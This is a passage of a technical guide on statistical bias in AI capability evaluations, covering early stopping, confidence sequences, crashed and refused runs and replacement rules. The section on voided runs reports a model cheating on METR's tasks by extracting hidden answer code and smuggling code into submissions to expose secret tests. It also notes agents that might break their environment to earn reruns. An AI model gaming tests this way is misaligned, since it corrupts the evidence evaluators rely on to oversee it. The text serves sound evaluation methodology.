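- `complete_task` runs at the end and can add notes to the log.

(Inspect calls a single problem a "sample", an attempt an "epoch" and the whole suite a "task".)

AISI suggests three uses of early stopping: skipping the remaining attempts on a problem after consistent passes or failures, concentrating on problems near the limit of the model's ability, and skipping attempts that are unlikely to add information. All three make the attempt count depend on the outcome. The sample code on the same page is much less harmful because it skips each attempt with a probability of one half, regardless of earlier scores. The counts are therefore unequal but unrelated to the results, and the design-effect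 formulas still apply.

A log with three attempts and no passes could come from either kind of rule or from an exhausted budget. Inspect records the name of the stopping procedure and everything it skipped, but a reason for each skip is optional. Evaluators should record the reason, because most of the corrections below require knowing the exact rule.

### Two rules on one suite

Suppose a large suite has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The model passes 50 per cent of attempts on the easy tasks and 5 per cent on the hard ones, so its true average is 27.5 per cent. One team of evaluators stops each task at its first success or after five attempts. Another team gives up on a task if its first three attempts all fail, and otherwise runs ten. The table shows what each team would record on average.

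| | Stop at first success, at most 5 | Stop after three opening failures, otherwise 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts, easy task | 1.94 | 9.13 |
| Average attempts, hard task | 4.52 | 4.00 |
| Average recorded rate, easy task | 68.9% | 45.6% |
| Average recorded rate, hard task | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Pooled rate | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| Task-averaged rate | 39.8% | 23.8% |

None of the four scores is close to 27.5 per cent, and for each rule the pooled and task-averaged rates err in opposite directions.

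The pooled rate is wrong because it weights each task by its number of attempts. On any one task, the expected number of successes is the true success rate times the expected number of attempts, under any stopping rule that uses only past results. For example, easy tasks under the first-success rule average 0.97 successes in 1.94 attempts, which is 50 per cent. If all tasks were equally hard, the pooled rate of a large suite would therefore be right under either rule. But the first-success rule ends easy tasks quickly, so hard tasks account for 70 per cent of the attempts and the score is too low. The three-failures rule ends hard tasks quickly, so they account for only 30 per cent of the attempts and the score is too high.

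The task-averaged rate is biased because each rule ends a task early after one kind of luck but not the other. Under the first-success rule, a lucky pass on the first attempt ends the task with a recorded rate of 100 per cent, and no later failures can lower it. Under the three-failures rule, an unlucky start ends the task with a recorded rate of zero, while a lucky start is followed by seven more attempts, which usually lower the rate.

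For a single task with true success rate p, the three-failures rule gives an expected recorded rate of

p × [1 − 0.7 (1 − p)³]

The recorded rate is successes divided by ten if the task goes on and zero if it stops, so on average it falls short of the true rate in proportion to the attempts the rule saves. At a true rate of 10 per cent, the expected recorded rate is 4.9 per cent. As the true rate approaches zero, the recorded rate approaches 30 per cent of it. If every task in a suite had a true rate of 10 per cent, the task-averaged score would centre just under a threshold of 5 per cent, half the model's true rate. The first-success rule errs on the cautious side in a task-averaged score because, at low success rates, it inflates each task's rate by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3.

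More data shrinks the standard error but does not remove the bias. With a thousand tasks from this suite, the pooled rate under the first-success rule has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, even as an estimate for the wider class of tasks. The estimate is centred 9 points below the true value, more than ten standard errors away.

Whether a rule causes bias also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the score is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in five attempts, the first-success rule causes no bias, because later attempts cannot change the result. The three-failures rule biases such a score heavily. The model would solve 40 per cent of the hard tasks at least once in ten attempts, which is the rate that matters for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Under the three-failures rule, the evaluators would record a success on only 14 per cent of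 those tasks.

### Correcting the estimate for the rule

Early drug trials have the same problem. A common design treats a small group of patients, stops if too few respond, and otherwise recruits more. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains why the observed proportion of responders in such trials is, on average, lower than the true response rate. When the first group has an unusually low response rate, the trial ends, so no second group can offset it. The three-failures rule is this design with a first group of three attempts.

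Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published a general remedy in 1946. It starts from the result of the first attempt, which is an unbiased estimate of the success rate because the first attempt happens under any stopping rule. A single result is very noisy, so the method replaces it with an average over every order of passes and failures that could have led to the same final count. *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* derives an estimator of this kind by treating the run of results as a random walk that ends at a boundary.

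Suppose a task under the three-failures rule ends with one success in ten attempts. The success must have come in one of the first three attempts, because otherwise the evaluators would have stopped after the third. It is equally likely to have come in any of those three, so the chance that it came in the first, which is the unbiased estimate, is one third. The estimate has to be this high, despite the nine failures, to compensate for the tasks with the same true rate that ended at zero after three failures.

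*Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials* credits Whitehead with a gentler correction, which estimates the true rate as the value at which the expected recorded rate would equal the observed one. The table compares the two corrections for the three-failures rule.

| Result on the task | Recorded rate | Whitehead's correction | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
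| 1 of 10 | 10% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 53.7% | 54.5% |

The unbiased estimate is less precise than the recorded rate. For a task with a true rate of 10 per cent, the unbiased estimate has a standard error of 16.5 percentage points, the same as 3.3 independent attempts would give, although the rule uses 4.9 on average. The recorded rate is biased, but its typical error (the root mean squared error) is only 10.5 points, so on one task it is usually closer to the truth. Averaging over tasks reverses this, because it reduces noise but not bias. With ten such tasks, the typical error is 5.2 points for the unbiased estimate and 5.9 for the recorded rate. With a hundred, the errors are 1.7 and 5.2.

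Correcting the bias wastes much more data under the first-success rule. Each final count can come from only one order of outcomes, so averaging over orders changes nothing, and the unbiased estimate is the result of the first attempt. The evaluators run an average of 3.2 attempts per task, but this estimate uses only the first.

*Unbiased Estimation Following Selection for Bernoulli Populations* (Sanchez, 1989) gives a general method for sequential experiments on several pass-or-fail populations. In a capability test, that would cover a stopping rule in which results on one task affect when testing on another ends. All these methods need a rule that the evaluators wrote down and followed. If someone watched the results come in and stopped when the outcome looked clear, nobody can list the orders of passes and failures that would have led to the same count.

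### Fresh attempts and counts fixed in advance

Evaluators could also use one set of attempts to decide how many scored attempts each task gets, and a separate set to produce the score. They could run three pilot attempts on every task, then three fresh attempts on tasks with no pilot success and seven on the rest, and score only the fresh ones. The pilot results cannot bias the fresh ones, so the expected task-averaged score in the example is 27.5 per cent. Pooling the fresh attempts would still give 34 per cent, because easy tasks get more of them.

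The design uses an average of 8.0 attempts per task and discards three of them, or 37 per cent. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* does not recommend estimating from second-stage data alone in medical trials, because discarding patients' data is inefficient and potentially unethical. In AI evaluation, the only concern is the cost of the discarded attempts.

This works only if every task gets some fresh attempts. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials* derives unbiased estimates for treatments that continue to the second stage, which is what a drug developer needs. A capability score must also include the tasks that did not continue. If the evaluators ran fresh attempts only on tasks with a pilot success and averaged over those, the score would centre on 43.7 per cent, because most of the hard tasks would be missing.

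Evaluators can also save attempts by choosing every run before they see any outcome. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a test with 880 coding tasks, five planned runs per task and a budget of 1,100 attempts. They run each task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The average of the task averages is then an unbiased estimate of the result from all the planned runs. The repeated tasks show how often the results of two runs differ, which determines the width of the interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave a narrower interval on average than drawing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6 per cent. They warn that their guarantee would need a separate argument if earlier outcomes decided which tasks to repeat.

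### Confidence sequences

Even when the score is unbiased, an evaluator who checks the upper limit after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below the threshold will too often claim wrongly that the true rate is below the threshold. Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 5 per cent and the attempts are independent. The evaluator plans to claim that the rate is below 5 per cent if she sees no successes in 59 attempts, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. Each test alone has at most a 5 per cent risk of a false claim. An evaluator who applies them in turn and stops at the first that supports the claim has a 9.3 per cent risk.

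A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, built so that there is a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true value. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), on tests of game-playing agents, notes that a confidence sequence remains valid when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly and uses them to decide when to stop, while an ordinary interval does not.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points:

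half-width after n attempts = √[ log(2 / δ_n) / 2n ], where δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

and δ is the total risk of error, here 0.05. After 100 attempts the half-width is 25.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the matching interval with a fixed number of attempts. A half-width of 5 points takes about 4,170 attempts instead of 738. Both intervals allow for any success rate, so they are very loose for a model that nearly always fails. Newer methods do better by adapting to the data. *CELEUS* (2026) shows that its intervals need fewer evaluated items to reach a target precision when the results vary less.

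The two stopping rules above would violate a condition of these guarantees. *AV-AIVAT* assumes that each new observation has the same expected value whatever has happened before. An evaluator who stops easy tasks at their first success draws her next attempts from a harder set, so their expected value falls. A confidence sequence for the pooled rate would account for her repeated checks, but not for this change in the mix of tasks. She could run a separate sequence for each task, though the estimates would be imprecise with few attempts, or choose tasks at random with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods for this kind of adaptive sampling and cites an analysis that found choosing tasks uniformly at random may be competitive.

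The evaluator also has to decide what the sequence covers. *CELEUS* divides the permitted error into one part for estimating the average over the pool of test items and another for generalizing from that pool to the population it was drawn from. This is the same distinction as between the fixed-task reading and a claim about a wider class of tasks.

### Hierarchical models and optstop

Bayesian methods handle early stopping differently. Their starting point is the likelihood, the probability of the observed results for each possible success rate. For s successes in n attempts it is

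(number of possible orders) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

The stopping rule affects only the number of possible orders of successes and failures, which does not depend on p, so it does not change which success rates the data favour. An evaluator who fits a model to each task's successes and attempts, instead of its observed success rate, does not need to know the rule, provided that the rule depended only on results in the data.

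The model also needs an assumption about how success rates vary across tasks, and a hierarchical model estimates that variation from the tasks themselves. For simplicity, suppose the evaluators in the example know that half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 50 per cent, and half are hard, with a rate of 5 per cent, but not which are which. The first three attempts all fail on 12.5 per cent of easy tasks and 85.7 per cent of hard ones. A task that stopped there therefore has an 87 per cent probability of being hard, and its expected success rate is 10.7 per cent, compared with an observed rate of zero. The tasks that went on to ten attempts have an expected rate of 43.7 per cent, compared with an observed 46.8 per cent. Averaged over the whole suite, the expected rates give 27.5 per cent, the true average. In practice nobody knows the two rates, so the correction is only as good as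 the assumed shape of the distribution, and tasks with three failures and no successes provide little information about that shape near zero.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, builds this idea into optstop, an AISI tool that connects to Inspect's stopping functions. The model assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). As results arrive, optstop recalculates a 97 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with that probability under the model. It applies two rules, both to individual tasks and to the whole group:

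- **Precision:** stop when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points in the main validation.
- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has almost ceased to narrow, which serves as a fallback when the target width is out of reach.

If neither condition is met, the test runs to its full budget.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can easily fail many times in a row at the start, which makes the interval look misleadingly precise. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 1 point instead of 5. The stabilisation rule also becomes five times stricter.

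#### What the validation covers

Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. Every test ran in full while the tool recorded where it would have stopped (shadow mode), so the early-stopped and full scores came from the same data. Stopping early would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average. The savings were largest on tasks with continuous scores, which carry more information per attempt, and ranged from 59 to 84 per cent on pass-or-fail tasks.

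The pass-or-fail test with the lowest score was GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, at about 5 per cent. Early stopping would have ended it after 318 of 2,000 attempts, with every problem tried at least once. Pilditch compared the stopped and full runs problem by problem and found that stopping lowered the score by about 0.7 percentage points, with a plausible range from a rise of 1.0 to a fall of 2.5. An evaluator measuring general ability could ignore such a difference, but a fall of 2.5 points is half of a 5 per cent threshold.

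The savings also seem to have come from ending whole tests early rather than individual tasks. By optstop's formula, even ten straight failures leave an interval about 24 points wide for a single task. If the target for individual tasks was also 5 points, no task could have reached it within ten attempts. Tasks in the shortened pass-or-fail tests therefore probably had almost equal attempt counts, so the validation provides little evidence about tests in which some tasks stop after three attempts and others run to ten.

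In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true average 94 per cent of the time did so about 80 per cent of the time. Pilditch attributes this partly to the indirect way in which the model estimates the population average. The variance formula suggests that the shortfall arises because optstop averages over the tasks in the test, which matches the fixed-task reading, while the simulation compared its intervals with the average of the population the tasks came from. The simulated tasks had a ρ of 1/11 and ten attempts each, so differences between tasks and noise between attempts contributed equally to the variance. An interval that covers only the noise would then contain the population average 82 per cent of the time. With the same number of attempts and a ρ of 0.3, it would do so only 59 per cent of the time. Evaluators who use optstop for claims about a wider class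 of tasks should therefore add the variance between tasks themselves.

#### Long tasks with almost no successes

The tests used in inability arguments can be very different from those in this validation, with perhaps ten tasks that take a model hours and success rates near zero. The safeguard for rates below 1 per cent was never triggered in the nine main tests, and Pilditch checked it on synthetic data with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. At a nominal success rate of 1 per cent (0.65 per cent in the data generated), optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7 per cent. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8 per cent.

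That simulation switched the safeguard on when the estimate was below 10 per cent, but the default threshold is 1 per cent. The estimate at attempt 120 was 2.7 per cent, so if optstop compares that estimate with the default threshold, the safeguard would not have been active when it was needed. Evaluators who expect very few successes should raise the threshold, and can check the effect in shadow mode.

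A test with ten tasks and ten attempts at each has 100 attempts, far fewer than 910. At a success rate of 1 per cent, its interval would be about 4 points wide even if every attempt were independent, so it could not reach the 1-point target. With the safeguard active, the test would probably run to its full budget and save nothing. This is the right behaviour, but the headline savings therefore do not apply to such tests.

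The model's starting assumptions also affect the estimate more in a small test. By default, optstop assumes before any data that success rates between 5 and 95 per cent are most likely, and Pilditch estimates that it takes 10 to 20 tasks with moderate success rates to override a wrong assumption. The software also keeps every task's rate above 0.25 per cent for numerical reasons. Both choices raise the estimate when the true rate is near zero. This is the cautious direction for an inability argument, but the reported estimate would reflect the assumptions as much as the results.

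The order in which results arrive can also bias the estimate. Pilditch's method requires tasks to run in random order, but Inspect does not shuffle them by default. Even with shuffling on, only the order in which attempts start is random. If many long attempts run in parallel, the quicker ones finish first, and these may be mostly early failures or easy successes. An interval calculated at that point describes only the quick attempts. Pilditch replayed the nine main tests in 15 random orders each, but this does not address the problem.

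AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which announced the tool, gives another reason to use it carefully. AISI had found that tests with fixed budgets can underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. Evaluators who use the savings from early stopping for longer attempts may get closer to the model's real ability, but stopping after a few short failures would add to the underestimate.

### Stopping a task and cutting off an attempt

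All of these rules skip attempts that have not started, so every verdict in the log comes from a complete attempt. Evaluators can also interrupt a running attempt. AISI's *Control Channel* lists Inspect commands that cancel an attempt, restart one that crashed or was cancelled, or score an attempt's work so far without ending the attempt. A cancelled attempt has no verdict, so it is a kind of lost run. Restarting only the attempts that seemed to be failing would give the model extra chances and raise its score.

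*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records a predicted outcome for each run it stops early. It uses two classifiers trained on more than 21,000 recorded runs by other agents, one to predict success and the other failure, and ends a run when either is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the method ended about 35 per cent of runs early with 95 per cent accuracy and saved 26 per cent of the steps. The share of bugs that each agent fixed changed by 1.1 percentage points on average.

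A change of 1.1 points hardly matters for agents that fix most of the bugs, but it is more than a third of a score of 3 per cent. Wrong predictions of failure matter most to an inability argument, and they are most likely when a new model recovers from situations in which earlier agents gave up. Prediction is even harder on capture-the-flag tasks, because the model may find the flag only at the very end. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the deciding event comes at the last step, an unfinished run gives no information about its outcome, so the number of verdicts cannot exceed the number of complete runs the budget allows. Shi and colleagues avoid that limit only to the extent that a new agent behaves like the ones in their training data.

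None of the corrections for stopping rules can repair a wrong verdict. Evaluators can instead let a random share of the unpromising attempts continue and give their results more weight. If one in ten continues and each result counts ten times, the score remains unbiased, because on average the continued attempts represent the ones that the evaluators cut off. However, the score becomes much noisier. In a test of 100 attempts, one success among the continued attempts would raise the score by 10 percentage points.

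## Crashed, timed-out and excluded runs

Evaluators who stop a task early can report the rule they followed, but a crash follows no rule that anyone chose, and nobody knows whether the run would have passed or failed. Lost runs are common when agents work for hours. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to speed up scientific software, reports 349 unusable runs by eight agents in the course of filling 768 planned slots. In 215 of them, the connection to the model failed despite repeated tries, and infrastructure cancellations ended another 108.

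Runs can also end without a normal verdict because the agent reaches a time or token limit, the model refuses to continue, or a safety filter stops the run. Evaluators void other runs after finding that the model cheated or the task was faulty. In each case they can drop the run, count it as a failure or repeat it.

### Dropping, failing and rerunning

Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 10 per cent. Suppose also that crashes end 10 per cent of the attempts that would have failed and 40 per cent of those that would have succeeded, perhaps because successful attempts run longer and use more memory. Out of 100 attempts, 6 of the 10 that would have succeeded finish, as do 81 of the 90 that would have failed. The evaluators therefore record 6 passes in 87 finished attempts, a success rate of about 7 per cent.

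| Treatment of the 13 crashed runs | Average recorded rate | Correct on average if |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6.9% | they would have passed as often as the runs that finished |
| Count them as failures | 6.0% | all of them would have failed |
| Rerun until each slot has a verdict | 6.9% | they would have passed as often as the runs that finished |

Rerunning restores the planned number of verdicts, but it gives the same biased average as dropping because each new attempt runs the same lopsided risk of crashing. For both treatments,

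recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes that finish) / (share of failures that finish)

In the example, this gives odds of 1/9 × 0.6/0.9 = 2/27, or a rate of 6.9 per cent. With the same crash rates, a model with a true rate of 7 per cent would have a recorded rate of 4.8 per cent on average, below a 5 per cent threshold.

The number of crashes does not show whether dropping them biases the estimate. If runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed both crashed 13 per cent of the time, the evaluators would again lose 13 runs in 100, but dropping them would only reduce the number of attempts and therefore the precision. Counting them as failures would be the mistake in that case, because it would lower a 10 per cent success rate to 8.7 per cent.

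Counting lost runs as failures cannot raise the score above what a complete test would have shown. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of data analysis in biology, counts crashed runs this way and calls the choice conservative. That is true when a developer wants to claim that a model is good at something, but the same choice favours the developer in an inability argument, where the claim is that the model cannot do something.

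Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to AI tests:

- **Missing completely at random:** every attempt has the same chance of being lost.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on something the evaluators recorded, such as which task it was.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on the result that the attempt would have had.

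If some tasks crash more often than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the pooled rate shifts towards the success rates of the tasks that crash least. Such crashes don't bias the task-averaged and threat-weighted scores, as long as every task keeps at least one verdict.

The paper lists safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as causes of data missing completely at random. For refusals, this seems wrong in most capability tests. In *Accelerate Bench*, safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three particular tasks out of 32 because they misclassified the sessions as cybersecurity or biology work. A test of cyber capability would probably trigger such filters most on the tasks most relevant to the threat.

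### Evidence on which runs are lost

Runs that crash can be mostly ones that would have failed anyway. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processor use. With the limits strictly enforced, 5.8 per cent of runs ended in infrastructure errors, often because a brief spike in memory use killed the run. With three times the specified resources, errors fell to 2.1 per cent, but the score changed only within noise. Most of the crashed runs were not heading towards a correct solution, so dropping them would have overstated the model's ability.

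Above three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Runs that no longer ended in errors can explain at most 1.6 of those points. The rest must come from runs that had previously finished and failed. Anthropic explains that the extra resources allowed approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software libraries. In total, the score rose by 6 points between the strictest setting and no limits. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

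Time limits seem to remove more of the successes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had timed out. The share ranged from 18 to 68 per cent depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with another. With limits up to 32 times longer, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. Many of the timed-out runs with the slower harness would therefore have succeeded with more time.

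Whether a timeout counts as a failure or a lost run depends on the claim. A timeout at two hours is a failure if the claim is that the model cannot do the task within two hours. But attackers seldom have such a deadline, so an argument that a model cannot do a task at all needs a time limit long enough not to affect the result. Terminal-Bench moved in this direction with version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours. The strongest models now rarely or never time out, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. The maintainers also removed two tasks because of refusals. That is reasonable for a coding leaderboard, but in a cyber test it would remove evidence about the capabilities being tested.

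The treatment of a few refusals can change a model's score by as much as the difference between leading models. *Accelerate Bench* scores an agent by the average share of running time that its program saves. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.4 per cent if its three refused tasks count as failures and 65.6 per cent if they are dropped. It scores 65.2 per cent if another Claude model's results are substituted on those tasks, which imitates the automatic fallback that Anthropic's software normally provides. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first with 67.4 per cent, and its lead over Opus 5.5 is 8.0 points if refusals count as failures but 2.2 points with the substituted results. None of the three figures for Opus 5.5 shows what it could have done on those tasks without the filters, which is the evidence an inability argument needs.

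### Worst-case limits for the ten-task log

When evaluators do not know why runs are missing, they can still calculate the range of scores that the complete test could have produced. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes this approach, called partial identification, and credits it to Charles Manski. The lowest possible score comes from assuming that every missing attempt failed, and the highest from assuming that every one succeeded. For M_i planned attempts on task i, of which s_i succeeded and m_i are missing,

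lowest score = Σ W_i s_i / M_i

highest score = Σ W_i (s_i + m_i) / M_i

The gap between them is the share of planned attempts that are missing, averaged with the task weights.

The ten-task log has 64 of its 100 planned attempts. Four tasks are each missing 5 attempts, and tasks 9 and 10 are each missing 8. The table compares the highest possible score on all 100 attempts, if the model passed none of the 64, with the effect of the missing attempts on the standard error. That effect is calculated from the design effects at a ρ of 0.3 and a true success rate of 5 per cent.

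| Weights | Highest possible score | Standard error, 100 attempts (points) | Standard error, 64 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36% | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 10 attempts each | 18% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 5 attempts each | 43% | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 2 attempts each | 58% | 5.9 | 7.7 |

In the last row, the missing attempts raise the standard error by less than 2 points, but the score with them included could be as high as 58 per cent. The design effect accounts for having fewer attempts but assumes that the missing ones resembled the rest. The worst-case limit drops that assumption, but it covers only the 100 planned runs, so the true success rate could be higher.

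If tasks 9 and 10 each have one pass, the task-averaged score is 10 per cent when the evaluators drop the missing attempts and 2 per cent when they count them as failures. The worst-case limits are 2 and 38 per cent. Under the threat weights, with those two tasks classed as critical, the score with missing attempts dropped is 30 per cent and the limits are 6 and 64 per cent.

If all 64 completed attempts failed, it is implausible that all 36 lost attempts would have succeeded. It is more useful to calculate how many of them would have had to succeed for the score to reach the threshold. With equal weights, each planned attempt is worth 1 point, so five successes among the 36 would bring the score to 5 per cent. If tasks 9 and 10 are critical, each attempt on them is worth 3 points, and two successes among their 16 lost attempts would be enough. The evaluators then have to argue that two such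 successes are implausible.

They can do this best if they know when each run was lost. A crash before the model takes its first action cannot depend on how well the model would have done. Suppose 30 of the 36 lost attempts crashed during setup and the other six were lost midway, three each on tasks 9 and 10. Excluding the 30 and counting the six as successes gives a highest possible success rate of 3 out of 5 on each of those two tasks. The upper limit then falls from 36 to 12 per cent with equal weights and from 58 to 36 per cent with the threat weights.

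Published tests vary a lot in how many results are missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports verdicts for 2,062 of 2,073 runs in its additional experiments, so the worst-case limits would be only about half a percentage point apart if all runs counted equally. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), Fable 5 returned empty responses in 19.6 per cent of runs in one experiment and 17.5 per cent in another. The paper gives limits calculated by allowing each missing result to be 0 or 1, and notes that they are not confidence intervals.

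### Replacing a lost run

Evaluators who rerun lost attempts often start several replacements at once. If they keep whichever finishes first, they select by speed. Suppose the true success rate is 10 per cent and successful attempts always take longer than failed ones. If evaluators start two replacements and keep the first to finish, they record a success only when both would have succeeded, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If successful attempts are always faster, they record a success whenever either would have succeeded, which happens 19 per cent of the time. Filling 36 of 100 slots this way would give an average pooled rate of 6.8 per cent if successes are slower and 13.2 per cent if they are faster.

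The remedy is to number the runs before starting them and keep the run with the designated number, however late it finishes. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule in a system that starts extra attempts before it knows how many each task will need. Once the counts are known, the system keeps the lowest-numbered attempts on each task and discards the others, even if they finished earlier.

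Version 1.0 of *Accelerate Bench* counted only the three most recently completed runs of each agent on each task, which excluded 65 otherwise valid runs. Scores did not affect the selection, but choosing by completion time can still favour slow runs when several start together. In version 1.1, the evaluators choose the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is.

Before they see the results, evaluators also need to write a rule for which runs can be replaced. *Async-RBench* (2026) allows reruns only for documented infrastructure faults, with the same task, settings and repetition number, and never takes the best of several valid attempts. But the agent may itself cause a documented fault, for example by filling the disk or disabling the network. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, therefore replaces runs that fail during setup but scores every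 run once the agent has started work. If the environment is too damaged for the grader to run, the agent scores zero, so it cannot get another attempt by breaking the environment.

Ending a test at a fixed time also favours fast runs, because slow ones are still unfinished. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes the same risk in training, where a system that collects results as they arrive can take more from tasks that finish or fail quickly. In two runs, the number of training steps per task stayed within 2 of the median, with a coefficient of variation of about 2 per cent. These figures show that training was balanced across tasks, but they do not measure the balance between successes and failures on the same task.

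### Retries and checkpoints in Inspect

By default, an error in one attempt stops the whole test in Inspect. Evaluators can choose to tolerate a certain number or share of errors instead, and then the failed attempts receive no score, which amounts to dropping them. According to Inspect's *Handling Errors*, two other settings change this:

- `retry_on_error` reruns a failed attempt up to a chosen number of times and records the errors that led to each retry.
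- `score_on_error` scores whatever work the agent had done when the error occurred, after any retries have run out. An attempt that crashed halfway will usually fail, but one that had already found the flag may pass.

In Inspect, a refusal does not count as an error by default. The attempt continues, and the grader scores whatever the agent produced. Evaluators can set an option to count refusals as errors, but with the default error setting, the first refusal then stops the entire test.

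The documentation also warns that retries can distort the results, for example when a bug in the agent affects only some kinds of input, which then get more chances. It recommends checking afterwards that retried attempts do not have very different results from the others. This check can reveal that the tasks that crash are unusually easy or hard, but it would miss the bias in the worked case, where retried and other attempts would both pass 6.9 per cent of the time. Reading the transcripts of the crashed runs to see how far the model had got would be more informative.

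Resuming a crashed run avoids the problem better than starting again. According to Inspect's *Agent Checkpointing*, the framework saves the agent's messages and chosen files, by default after every 500,000 tokens. A retry continues from the last saved point, so a run that was close to success keeps most of its progress. Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on 31 October, that makes retries after an error in a single attempt also resume from the latest checkpoint.

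A resumed run should also keep its original budget. Inspect restores the time and tokens already used and does not count the downtime. In version 1.0 of *Accelerate Bench*, a continued run got a new eight-hour budget. In an earlier snapshot of the data, 10 of 91 continuations exceeded eight hours when combined with the run they continued, so a few agents had more time than the rules allowed.

Checkpoints do not save running programs or open network connections, so a resumed agent loses any live session it had on a target machine. Inspect also will not resume from a snapshot that contains a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges, or a named pipe, which passes data between programs. Attackers commonly use both to gain higher privileges or remote control, so in a cyber test the runs that Inspect cannot resume may include some of the most successful ones. Evaluators can reduce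 this risk by leaving such files out of the saved directories, as the documentation advises, but the agent will then have to rebuild them.

### Runs voided for cheating and faulty tasks

A voided run differs from a crash because the evaluators have a complete transcript but do not accept the result. METR (2026) had many such runs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

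| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Compared with counting the runs as failures, dropping them multiplies the estimate by six, and counting them as successes multiplies it by at least 24. Dropping them also left no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. The fitted curve was then poorly constrained at the long end, which is probably why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

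Whether to count cheating runs as failures or drop them depends on when the model cheats. Suppose it would pass 10 of 100 attempts honestly. If it tries honestly first and cheats on half of the 90 attempts that are going badly, counting the cheating runs as failures gives the correct 10 per cent, while dropping them gives 10 out of 55, or 18 per cent. If it cheats from the start on half of all attempts, dropping those runs gives the correct 10 per cent, while counting them as failures gives 5 per cent. The transcript can help distinguish these cases, since it may show whether the model worked on the task before it used the exploit.

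A model that cheated in one run may cheat again if the run is repeated under the same conditions. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so evaluators could clarify the rules and repeat the test. They would have to repeat every attempt, because rerunning only the ones with cheating would mix results from two sets of instructions. However they score these runs, evaluators who argue that a model can't carry out cyberattacks should report the cheating separately, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself a cyber skill.

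Faulty tasks can turn valid solutions into recorded failures. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair, even though its makers had reviewed them extensively before release. The repairs moved individual scores by up to 12 points. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15 per cent to more than 50 per cent, mostly because the old graders had rejected correct solutions. The ranking of 19 agents changed little, but an inability argument depends on the score itself, so shifts of this size could move a model across a threshold.

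Some faults leave no error message. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors that looked like ordinary results, including a grader that had not run and actions credited to an agent that never took them. The evidence covers only two leaderboards, so it does not show how common such errors are. Evaluators would not count the affected attempts as lost runs, so their worst-case limits would be too narrow. Buchanan and colleagues rerun a known correct solution through each task's grader, which exposes a grader that has stopped working or rejects valid answers.

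## Upper bounds when every attempt failed

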